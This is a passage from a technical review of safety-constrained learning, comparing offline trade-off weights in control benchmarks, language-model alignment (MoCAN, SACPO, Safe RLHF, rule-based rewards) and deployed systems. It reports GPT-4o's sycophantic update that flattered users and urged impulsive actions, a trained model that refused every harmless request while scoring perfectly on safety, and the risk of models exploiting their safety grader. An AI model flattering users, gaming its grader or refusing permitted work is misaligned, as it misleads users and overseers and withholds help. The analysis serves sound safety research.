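Liu and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by removing data. Most algorithms had lower costs when they learned from more runs, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data. They also removed the higher-reward runs from the low-cost half of the data, which left a "tempting" dataset in which high reward mostly came with high cost. Costs usually rose in the Bullet tasks, whereas removing the higher-reward runs from the high-cost half tended to lower them. Safety can therefore depend on the mix of behaviours in a dataset as well as its size.

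Chen and colleagues point out that most recorded steps have no cost. A cost critic, the model that predicts the future cost of an action, can therefore fit the data well by predicting almost no cost for any action like those in the data. In the extreme case, the data contain no unsafe steps, so the recorded costs give no information about what is unsafe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this case and gives the learner a description of the constraint in addition to the data.

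Liu and colleagues regard inaccurate cost estimates as the key difficulty for methods like BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ. Chen and colleagues tested how well CPQ's cost critic ranked situations by future cost, checking its ranking against the true one from simulated runs. They used rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and a negative value means the ranking is partly reversed. They then retrained the critic on the same data without CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions.

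| Starting points | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, from the data | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, random | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun, from the data | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun, random | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Because the data were the same before and after, much of the error came from how CPQ trains its critic rather than from missing data. The weaker results from random starting points suggest that coverage matters too. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't be enough to meet a fixed limit.

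Chen and colleagues also tested correcting the critic and the trade-off weight λ separately as they continued training in the simulator, and found that neither correction was enough alone. When they retrained the critic but started λ at zero, costs rose far above the limit. Training with the original critic and a well-chosen starting λ went better than starting λ at zero, but still fell short of the best results.

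**Settings and implementation.** The same algorithm can satisfy the safety constraint in one paper and violate it badly in another. The table gives normalised costs for four cases that all three groups tested.

| Method and task | Liu and colleagues (limits 10, 20 and 40) | Chemingui and colleagues (limit 5) | Chen and colleagues (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ, CarRun | 1.79 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
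| CPQ, AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| BEAR-Lag, BallCircle | 3.09 | 10.92 | 0.95 |
| BEAR-Lag, CarRun | 7.78 | 30.17 | 0.85 |

The limits can't explain these differences, since CPQ did best in CarRun under the strictest limit. Chen and colleagues added runs from a random policy to the DSRL data, which may explain some of the gap, but the groups' settings probably explain more. A violation count therefore depends on the implementation and dataset as much as on the method.

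Readers can also mistake repeated results for independent confirmation. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes its results for several comparison methods from Liu and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the methods. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reran two methods, CAPS and CCAC, with their developers' code. However, it normalises cost by the range between a minimum and a maximum cost, so a value of 1 in its formula isn't the cost limit, unlike in the other papers.

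Many methods that met the cost limit in Bullet's circle tasks failed in Safety-Gymnasium's, although the tasks are almost identical. For example, CPQ's normalised cost for the circling car was 0.33 in Bullet and 2.29 in the easier Safety-Gymnasium version. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes, which last 500 steps instead of 300. That fits the theory, in which errors in estimated cost build up over time, but the simulators differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of episode length.

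### From simulators to other settings

Simulated tasks are easier than many real ones in some respects. Their recorded costs are exact, unlike learned safety scores. To imitate errors in the data, Liu and colleagues relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward. Several algorithms then performed much worse, and in Safety-Gymnasium CPQ's costs rose while its rewards fell. The policies also run in the same simulator that produced the data, so conditions don't change after training. The data also come from many policies instead of one reference policy.

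Control tasks are harder in other respects. An episode lasts between 100 and 1,000 steps, and one bad action can lead to a long series of unsafe states. A language model that answers a single prompt doesn't face this problem, and the KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy. A failure rate such as BCQ-Lag's 30 out of 38 tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often a language model would violate its safety limit. The comparison is closer for a language model that works as an agent, because its actions affect its later inputs and its mistakes can build up too.

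## Predicted and measured safety in language models

Unlike simulated control tasks, language models provide no record of true safety, so a score model, another language model or a person has to judge each response. The choice of judge determines which errors an experiment can detect.

### MoCAN's predictions

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of an offline multiplier with MoCAN, which computes λ from stored scores and then trains the model once. They chose eight safety margins, from 1.4 points below the reference policy's average score to 5.4 points above it. For each margin, they computed λ from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored two responses from each trained model to every prompt in a separate test set. The table compares the predicted and achieved changes in average safety.

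| λ | Predicted gain | Achieved gain (95% interval) | Middle of interval minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | +0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | +0.38 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | +0.41 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | −0.11 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | −0.16 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | −0.20 |

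The predictions were good. The interval midpoints were on average 0.22 points from the predictions, which spanned nearly 7 points. Two intervals lie entirely above their predictions, and none lies entirely below. Samples from the reference policy were therefore enough to predict the scores of policies that behaved quite differently from it.

At the three largest values of λ, which give the strictest margins, however, the middle of the interval is below the prediction, and the gap widens as λ grows. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance. If the gaps are real, too few responses per prompt is an unlikely cause, because that usually makes the predicted safety of a safer policy too low rather than too high. More likely, the network couldn't quite represent the target policy, or training stopped short of it. Closing the gap at λ = 2 would require raising λ by roughly 0.2, since predicted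 safety rises by only 1.1 points per unit of λ in that range.

The intervals reflect variation among the test responses but not among training runs, so a second model trained with the same λ could fall outside them. Mu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, averaged their results over five checkpoints because of variation late in training. MoCAN's training method, DPO, is probably more stable, but the table doesn't show whether it is.

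Two features of the experiment made prediction easier. Huang and colleagues generated text with a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to a tenth of the total probability. This removes many rare responses, which are the hardest to predict from samples. The reference policy, Alpaca-7B, also gave harmful responses about half the time in Dai and colleagues' tests, so the stored data contained plenty of harmful and harmless responses. If one response in 10,000 were harmful instead, the 128,000 stored responses would include only about 13 harmful ones.

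### When the judge also set the weight

The same score models were used to set λ, rank the training pairs and evaluate the result. The test therefore shows that λ was about right for those scores and that the network came close to the intended policy, but it can't reveal errors in the scores. In the earlier example of an overrated refusal, the policy's true average was 0.37 below the limit, but this kind of test would have shown it meeting the limit exactly.

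Dai and colleagues trained the cost model that MoCAN used. On test data, it agreed with people's safe or unsafe labels 95.6% of the time, but it picked the response that people considered safer in only 74.5% of pairs. Some of those ranking errors are unavoidable, because annotators agreed on which response was safer only 66.5% of the time. In the second round of Safe RLHF, researchers added adversarial prompts, and the new cost model agreed with the safety labels only 84.5% of the time, which suggests that safety is harder to score on difficult prompts. None of these figures covers the responses of MoCAN's trained models, where errors would matter most.

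### Choosing between two stored responses

Latham and Moharrami also used learned scores to judge their result in a 2026 experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of response pairs labelled for safety and helpfulness. They maximised safety and constrained helpfulness, the reverse of the usual setup. The mathematics is the same, but a violation here means the policy was not helpful enough.

For each prompt, the policy only divided probability between two stored responses, and no language model was fine-tuned. The reference probabilities came from Alpaca-7B's average log-likelihood per token, and both learned scores were weighted sums of text-embedding features. The limit required the policy to achieve 70% of the largest possible improvement in the learned helpfulness score.

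| | Reference policy, training data | New policy, training data | New policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Average helpfulness score (limit −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Estimated violation | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The small violation on the training data is almost automatic, because the program calculates the new policy's exact average on those data and adjusts λ until the average is close to the limit. The test result is more informative, because it shows that λ also worked on about 7,000 examples that the program had not used. But Latham and Moharrami don't report the reference policy's score on the test data, so we can't rule out that the test prompts had more helpful responses available.

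This setting also avoids most of the difficulty of policy shift. Suppose the average log-likelihoods of two responses differ by 0.5. Their reference probabilities are then 62% and 38%, so no importance weight can exceed about 2.6, whatever the value of λ. The policy also can't produce a response missing from the data, whereas a language model that generates text freely can, and its importance weights have no such bound.

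The theoretical guarantee doesn't help much here. The experiment adjusted the step size by a rule the theorem doesn't cover, and it used the average of λ over 1,000 steps instead of the final value. The bound B on the fitted scores was also about 116, which makes the exponential factor in the error estimate greater than 10¹⁰⁰. Latham and Moharrami caution that the learned scores don't measure people's true welfare.

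### GPT-4 as an outside judge

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses from the trained models with responses from the reference policy. Models trained with a larger λ tended to win more often on safety and less often on helpfulness. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN's models were safer than those of the other methods tested. GPT-4 Turbo was not used to set λ, so the improvement was probably not just the result of errors in the cost model.

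But these comparisons don't test whether the models met their margins. A win rate measures how often a response is better than the reference policy's, not how much better. A model could win 90% of comparisons by being slightly less harmful each time and still miss a margin of several points. In the safety comparison, GPT-4 also had instructions to favour responses that followed the user's instructions, and to expect more helpful information from responses that were already safe. The safety win rate therefore partly measures helpfulness.

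Wachi and colleagues used similar instructions to test SACPO, which trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. They compared helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones. In early trials that used adversarial prompts to test both qualities, GPT-4 rated some safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

The table gives the model's win rate against the original Alpaca-7B for several values of λ. The first stage used DPO with β = 0.1. The second used either DPO or KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs.

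| λ | Helpfulness (DPO) | Safety (DPO) | Helpfulness (KTO) | Safety (KTO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no second stage) | 79.2% | 49.0% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% | 49.8% | 45.4% |

With DPO, the models became safer as λ rose to 4. Raising it to 10 reduced the helpfulness win rate by about 6 points without a measurable gain in safety. With KTO, no value of λ made the model much safer than the original, and larger values mainly made it less helpful. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO is unsuitable for the safety stage, but they don't determine the cause. Although λ has the same meaning for both losses in SACPO's theory, a developer who found a suitable value with one training loss couldn't assume that it would work with another.

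The published standard deviations, mostly about one percentage point or less, come from having GPT-4 judge the responses three times, so they leave out variation from the choice of prompts. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between DPO and KTO at λ = 10 is far larger than that, but the difference between λ = 4 and λ = 10 with DPO corresponds to a single prompt.

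P-SACPO merges models by averaging the parameters of the λ = 0 and λ = 10 models, and its results suggest that a merged model's nominal λ can be misleading. If merging averaged the multipliers too, a 25% share for the λ = 10 model would be equivalent to λ = 2.5, and a 50% share to λ = 5. These merged models won only 54.5% and 65.1% of the safety comparisons, whereas the models trained directly with λ = 2 and λ = 4 won 69.7% and 80.5%. Merging did preserve helpfulness, and with a 75% share for the λ = 10 model, the merged model won 76.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 76.8% on safety, which may be a better balance than that of any model in the table.

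Such a model can still give poor answers. When a tester asked how to dox someone (publish their personal information to harm them), the 75% model listed steps, mostly about consent and the law. The model trained with λ = 10 advised against it.

Wachi and colleagues set no numerical safety limit in these experiments, so the results can't show a violation. Their theorem about violations can't show whether one occurred either, because it assumes that the trained policy already meets the limit according to its estimated scores. The theorem's bound also contains the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the possible errors in the scores and in λ. If β is 0.1 and Γ is 0.5, this factor is about 22,000.

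### Fixed and updated weights

In the original Safe RLHF experiments, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) with a weight updated during training. The two lowest fixed weights favoured helpfulness too strongly, and the three highest favoured safety too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still preferred the model trained with the updated weight. They concluded that the balance between helpfulness and safety has to change during training.

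Their results show only that the updated multiplier did better than seven hand-picked weights, none of which was calculated from a limit or fell between 2 and 5. In theory, with a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same best policy as a successful updating method. The updated multiplier may have done better because it reached a value they hadn't tested, or because updating it improved the course of training.

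SACPO's results show that a model trained with a fixed weight can do better than one trained with an updated multiplier. With λ fixed at 4, its model won 68.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80.5% on safety, while the first-round Safe RLHF model won 59.6% and 69.2%. Wachi and colleagues describe the training conditions as the same, but SACPO uses DPO and Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the weight.

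In a 2025 experiment, Pandit and colleagues compared a weight fixed at 30 with one that varied between 3 and 10 during training. Their test included jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The varying weight moved nearly half of the unsafe responses to these prompts below the cost threshold for safety. With the fixed weight, every response was below the threshold, but the model became much less helpful because it also avoided borderline responses that were safe.

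The fixed weight was at least three times as large as the varying one, so its size may matter more than its being fixed. Pandit and colleagues also judged safety by a threshold on a learned cost, the same kind of score that guided the training. A response that stayed within the threshold by exploiting an error in the cost model would have counted as safe.

### Rule-based rewards and several judges

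Mu and colleagues provide a better check on the judge. They compared a model trained with rule-based rewards, whose mixing weights came from synthetic comparisons, against one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on human comparisons of safety.

Researchers on the team judged responses without knowing which model wrote them. In a separate test, automated judges rated responses to 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One judge used the same graded propositions as the training reward, and another was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier.

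| Training | No disallowed content (people) | Did not wrongly refuse (people) | Safe on WildChat (training grader) | Safe on WildChat (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 85.7% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.2% |

The rule-based weights removed most of the disallowed content without the many unnecessary refusals of the model trained on human safety data. But the 97.3% figure includes many low-risk requests. Of the 353 prompts that people judged, 283 called for a helpful answer and only 70 for a refusal. If all the disallowed content came in response to those 70, the model produced it for about 14% of them.

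If the model had learned to exploit its grader, the grader would probably give it a much higher safety rating than Llama Guard does, but the two ratings differ by only 0.8 percentage points. The gap is slightly larger, and in the same direction, for the model trained on human safety data, which never trained against the grader. The gap is therefore more likely to come from different definitions of safety than from exploitation.

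The judges' ratings differ much more for the model trained only for helpfulness. Compared with that model, rule-based rewards raised the safe share by 26.7 percentage points according to the training grader, but by only 9.5 points according to Llama Guard. This matters for methods such as MoCAN, which define the limit as a margin over the reference policy. If the limit required a gain of 20 points over the helpfulness-only model, the model trained with rule-based rewards would meet it according to the training grader but not according to Llama Guard.

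The balance between safety and unnecessary refusals depended on more than the fitted weights. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts that should be refused to prompts that should be answered, both safety and unnecessary refusals changed. A larger grader reduced unnecessary refusals while safety stayed about the same. A developer who reuses fitted weights with a different mix of prompts can therefore get a model with a different level of safety.

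In their first attempt with human safety data, training magnified an error in the reward model. The trained model refused every harmless request in the evaluation but got a perfect safety score, so measuring safety alone would have hidden the failure. The team traced the problem to the comparison data, which had too few examples of refusals of harmless requests being ranked low for the reward model to learn that such refusals were bad.

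### Human labels on new responses

Safe RLHF reports the largest safety improvement measured directly by human raters. Crowdworkers rated 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, but only 2.5% of those from the model that Dai and colleagues trained for three rounds. They collected new responses, retrained the score models and updated λ along the way, so the result doesn't show how well a weight computed once would have worked.

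The same experiment gives some support for using GPT-4 to judge which of two models is safer. Based on GPT-4's comparisons, the final model would beat Alpaca-7B on safety about 82% of the time, close to the 80% based on people's comparisons. The gap was larger on helpfulness, at 80% for GPT-4 and 89% for people. These results don't show that GPT-4 can determine whether a model meets a numerical safety limit.

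The 2026 best-of-N experiment described earlier is a more recent outside check because a separate classifier judged safety, but it didn't train a policy. None of the experiments in this section uses new human labels to check whether a limit used to compute λ offline holds.

Such a check would need only about 1,800 independently labelled responses to estimate the share of unsafe responses to within one percentage point, if that share were about 5%. MoCAN's limit is harder to check because it applies to an average score, and people can label a response as unsafe but can't score it on the safety model's scale. A limit on the share of unsafe responses would be easier to check, and a developer could still use it to compute λ by scoring safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0.

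## New prompts, further training and systems in use

Some methods use the trade-off weight, λ, only while training the policy. MoCAN, for example, uses λ to mark the preferred response in each training pair, and the finished model contains neither λ nor the safety limit. The weight therefore can't correct a fall in the model's average safety after release. Methods that apply λ while the model generates text continue to use it after release, but at the value the developer computed beforehand.

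### When the mix of prompts changes

As an earlier example showed, a new mix of prompts can make an unchanged policy violate its limit. It also changes the right multiplier. Suppose half of all prompts are hazardous and allow the three responses of the earlier example, with β = 1. The other half are ordinary, and every response to them has a safety score of 1. At λ = 1 the policy averages 0 on hazardous prompts and 1 on ordinary ones, so its overall average is 0.5. If the limit is also 0.5, λ = 1 is the right multiplier. The table shows what happens to the same policy when the proportions change.

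| Share of hazardous prompts | Average safety at λ = 1 | Right λ for this mix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 1.83 |

When 80% of prompts are hazardous, the policy violates the limit by 0.3. To meet the limit under every mix of prompts, a policy must meet it on each type separately. Here that would require a λ of 1.83 and would lower the average reward on hazardous prompts from 1 to 0.5. This would protect the developer against changes in the proportions of known types, but not against new types.

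Latham and Moharrami's guarantee doesn't apply to such changes, but it does allow the compared responses to come from sources other than the reference policy, as long as the comparisons cover the relevant features.

Prompt distributions change in deployed systems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

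### Training after the safety run

Developers and their customers often train a released model further, usually without the original safety term. Suppose someone uses the final policy from the three-response example (λ = 1.834, β = 1) as the reference policy and trains it again for reward alone, with the same β. The first run multiplied each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r + λg), and the second multiplies it by one proportional to exp(r), for a combined factor proportional to exp(2r + λg). Safety now has half as much weight relative to reward, and average safety falls from 0.5 to −0.11.

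Keeping the safety term at the old λ in the second run would raise average safety to 0.79, which is more cautious than the limit requires. The right value for the second run is 1, which leaves the policy unchanged.

Most fine-tuning teaches a model new material instead of optimizing the old reward again, but even harmless material can weaken safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful responses on their safety benchmark rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Mixing safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data lowered its rate only to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000.

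Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds. Most runs used LoRA, but 18 changed all of the model's parameters. Two language models judged the responses to 288 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

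| Original model | Versions with weakened refusal | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 15 | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 15 | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 9 of 15 | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 of 15 | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 10 of 15 | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 of 15 | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% |
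| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 15 | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9 of 15 | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters | 9 of 9 | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all parameters | 9 of 9 | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% |

The effect on refusal depended heavily on the type of training data. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 versions of the seven main models, and two other instruction datasets did so in 18 and 15 of 21. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, but the mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26, so a safety test of one fine-tuned version doesn't reliably predict the safety of another. In runs that weakened refusal, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after only 200 training examples, out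 of an eventual 22.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple linear classifier to each original model's internal states to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the model's answer began, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests, but the models refused fewer of them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take audio input.

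Neither set of experiments selected models by how their developers had set the safety weight, so the results don't test computed multipliers in particular. There is no obvious reason a computed λ would make safety more durable, since later training changes the parameters in the same way wherever λ came from. The right multiplier is also meant to make a policy meet its limit exactly, which leaves no room for deterioration, whereas too high a λ leaves some.

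### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

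A computed multiplier could fail in much the same way. In the three-response example, λ = 1.834 puts average safety exactly at the limit of 0.5. If a new signal adds 1 to the reward of the full answer and 0.5 to that of the partial answer, and λ stays the same, average safety falls to 0.22. Meeting the limit again would require raising λ to 2.334.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case describes no numerical limit on sycophancy and no weight calculated from stored samples, so the weights involved were mixing weights. The main reward, rather than a separate safety score, restrained sycophancy. OpenAI also had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release, so it had nothing from which to compute a multiplier.

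The checks before launch failed because the live trial relied on the same kind of data as the new reward signal, a problem that applies to computed weights too. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users in the trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's live trials use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on them. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI later said that launching anyway was the wrong decision.

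### Recommender systems

Published accounts of recommender, advertising and industrial systems don't attribute any constraint violation to a multiplier computed offline. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because companies have little reason to publish them and many of these systems recompute their weights often or have other safeguards. The accounts include some measurements of what happens when a weight stays fixed while the system around it changes.

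The most useful example comes from YouTube, which ranks candidate videos with a formula that weights several secondary goals. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the smallest weights that keep every secondary metric above a required minimum. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions. The program calculates which of the two each trial formula would rank higher, then averages each metric over the higher-ranked videos. Because the pairs are random, the data include videos that the current formula would seldom put near the top. With a single secondary metric, the program stops at the lowest weight that meets the minimum, much as the dual calculation does.

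To test the program, Chang and colleagues changed a model in a way they knew would lower one metric. In live use, the metric fell by 13.40% with a hand-set weight left unchanged, but by only 2.25% with a weight recomputed offline for the changed model. Recomputing the weight therefore removed about five sixths of the drop. The remaining drop is too large to be noise and is nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves this metric.

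The fixed weight was set by hand, so the experiment shows the danger of leaving a weight unchanged rather than a fault in offline calculation. The offline calculation was fairly accurate across 100 earlier live tests. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the measured changes, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. YouTube repeats the procedure regularly, for example daily, so no weight has to last long.

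*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) uses fixed multipliers to maximise viewing time without losing other user interactions. It compares five values of a shared multiplier, λ, between 0.00001 and 0.1. Interactions were best at 0.0001 and worse at lower and higher values. In theory, raising a shared multiplier can't lower the total of the constrained scores, so the decline at high values probably comes from training. The paper likewise suggests that overly strong constraints interfere with learning. A developer who raised λ to be safe could have made the constrained outcomes worse.

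### Advertising budgets

Online advertising has used multipliers for years. An advertiser with a fixed budget takes part in thousands of auctions, and the multiplier on the budget sets how much value each unit of money must bring. *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the direct equivalent of an offline λ, in which the advertiser finds the multiplier that minimises the dual function on a past record of auctions and uses it for all later bids. The paper shows that this works if the new auctions come from the same distributions as the old ones, but is not robust when the distributions differ.

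For example, suppose that last week an advertiser could choose from 500 slots worth 2 per pound spent and 500 worth 1.9. Each slot costs £1 and the budget is £500. With a multiplier of 1.95, the advertiser buys exactly the better half. If every slot's value per pound falls by 0.1 this week, the advertiser buys nothing with the same multiplier. If it rises by 0.1, the advertiser buys every slot until the money runs out. The response is all or nothing, as in the earlier examples without a KL penalty.

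The method that Balseiro and colleagues recommend uses the old multiplier only to draw up a spending plan. The plan lists how much that multiplier would have spent in each past auction, and a controller adjusts the current multiplier to follow it. With this method, losses grow gradually with the difference between past and present auctions. This result is a theorem about lost value, not a measurement from live auctions. Overspending can't occur in their model because the advertiser must stop when the budget is gone, whereas nothing automatically stops a chatbot from violating a limit on its average safety.

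Bidding systems in use also keep adjusting their parameters. In the live test described in *An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising* (2025), the bidding program uses the previous day's logs to recalculate its bid factor at each update, for example every 15 minutes. According to the paper, real traffic varied more than its simulation, especially for advertisers with small budgets. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) treats the right factor as unknown in advance and continually changing, and *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes the whole task as continual tuning of such parameters.

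*PRO-Bid* (2026) reports a seven-day live test on a large shopping platform, in which a learned policy set the bidding parameter at every time step. Compliance with advertisers' limits improved by 6.18%. The test compared complete bidding strategies, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting the parameter so often.

### Industrial control

Safety limits have held in at least one long trial that used weights computed from a fixed dataset. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from each of two server rooms in China. The policy then controlled the cooling units for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. It cut the energy used for cooling, relative to the servers' own use, by 14% to 21%, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the limit of 25°C.

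The reward subtracts weighted penalties for fan power, valve opening and two kinds of temperature. Each weight is one divided by the average size of its penalty in the dataset, which puts the penalties on a similar scale. These are mixing weights, because nobody solved for the value that would just meet the temperature limit. The temperature penalty starts before the limit. Before weighting, it is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above, so keeping temperatures further below the limit reduces the penalty.

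On a smaller test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the weight on air temperature by 5 and by 10. No version broke the limit in six-hour runs, and energy use hardly changed. If the limit had been hard to meet, a tenfold weight should have noticeably increased energy use. The policy probably met the limit easily at all three weights, so the result reveals little about how accurate the weight had to be. They also tried no lower weights. Still, the limit wasn't trivial, since two other learning methods, CQL and CCA, broke it on the same equipment.

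The trial had other protections. The data-centre operator at first let the policy control only four cooling units per room while conventional controllers ran the rest, then increased this to six and finally to all 10 or 11. Zhan and colleagues inspected candidate policies before giving them control, and their design allows for retraining on new records every few months.

An earlier system came closer to using a true multiplier. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to improve combustion in coal-fired power plants, with a limit on a weighted sum of safety costs. During training, λ rose or fell with the cost, which they estimated from one to two years of records and a simulator learned from those records. Four plants used the system, and operations stayed safe. But human operators carried out its recommendations, most tests lasted one to two hours, and the published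 plant results cover efficiency and emissions, not costs measured against the limit. The results therefore can't show whether the multiplier alone would have kept the plants within the limit.

Some limits don't depend on a weight. Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran live experiments at two commercial sites and cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that their system could guarantee limits on its own actions by construction, such as a permitted range for a setting, but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within their limits. A chatbot's average safety is more like a sensor reading, because it depends on prompts that the developer doesn't control.

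Correcting unsafe actions during use can also work better than penalising them in training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling method that first imitated existing control and then corrected any unsafe action before it was carried out. This method had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward. The review adds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployed systems.

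## Updating the weights and adding safety margins

A developer who suspects that λ is wrong has two main remedies. One is to measure the trained policy and change λ accordingly. The other is to train for a stricter limit than the real one, so that a moderate error still leaves the policy safe.

### Measuring the current policy

The standard update moves λ a short distance against the slope of the dual function:

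λ ← max(0, λ − η · (average safety of the current policy − b))

Here η is the step size and b is the limit. The offline calculation estimates the same slope by reweighting the reference policy's responses. This update needs no importance weights because it uses the current policy's responses.

In the three-response example with β = 1 and a limit of 0.5, suppose η = 1 and the developer trains fully at each λ.

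| Updates so far | λ | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.46 |

λ approaches the right value, 1.834, from below, so every policy on the way violates the limit. A developer who started from a slightly low offline estimate, such as 1.69, would skip the first three rounds of training.

The update can also correct for the parametrisation gap, which the offline calculation ignores. At λ = 1.834, the crude network described earlier has an average safety of 0.454. One update raises λ to 1.880, and further updates bring it close to 1.924, where that network meets the limit.

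### Iterative dualization

Zhang and colleagues, who analysed the parametrisation gap, turned this update into a method called CAID (constrained alignment via iterative dualization). It starts from the λ that a one-shot method such as MoCAN would use. The developer trains the model for one pass over the data, samples 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, scores them, updates λ and trains again. Four passes give the model as much training as the one-shot model it is compared with.

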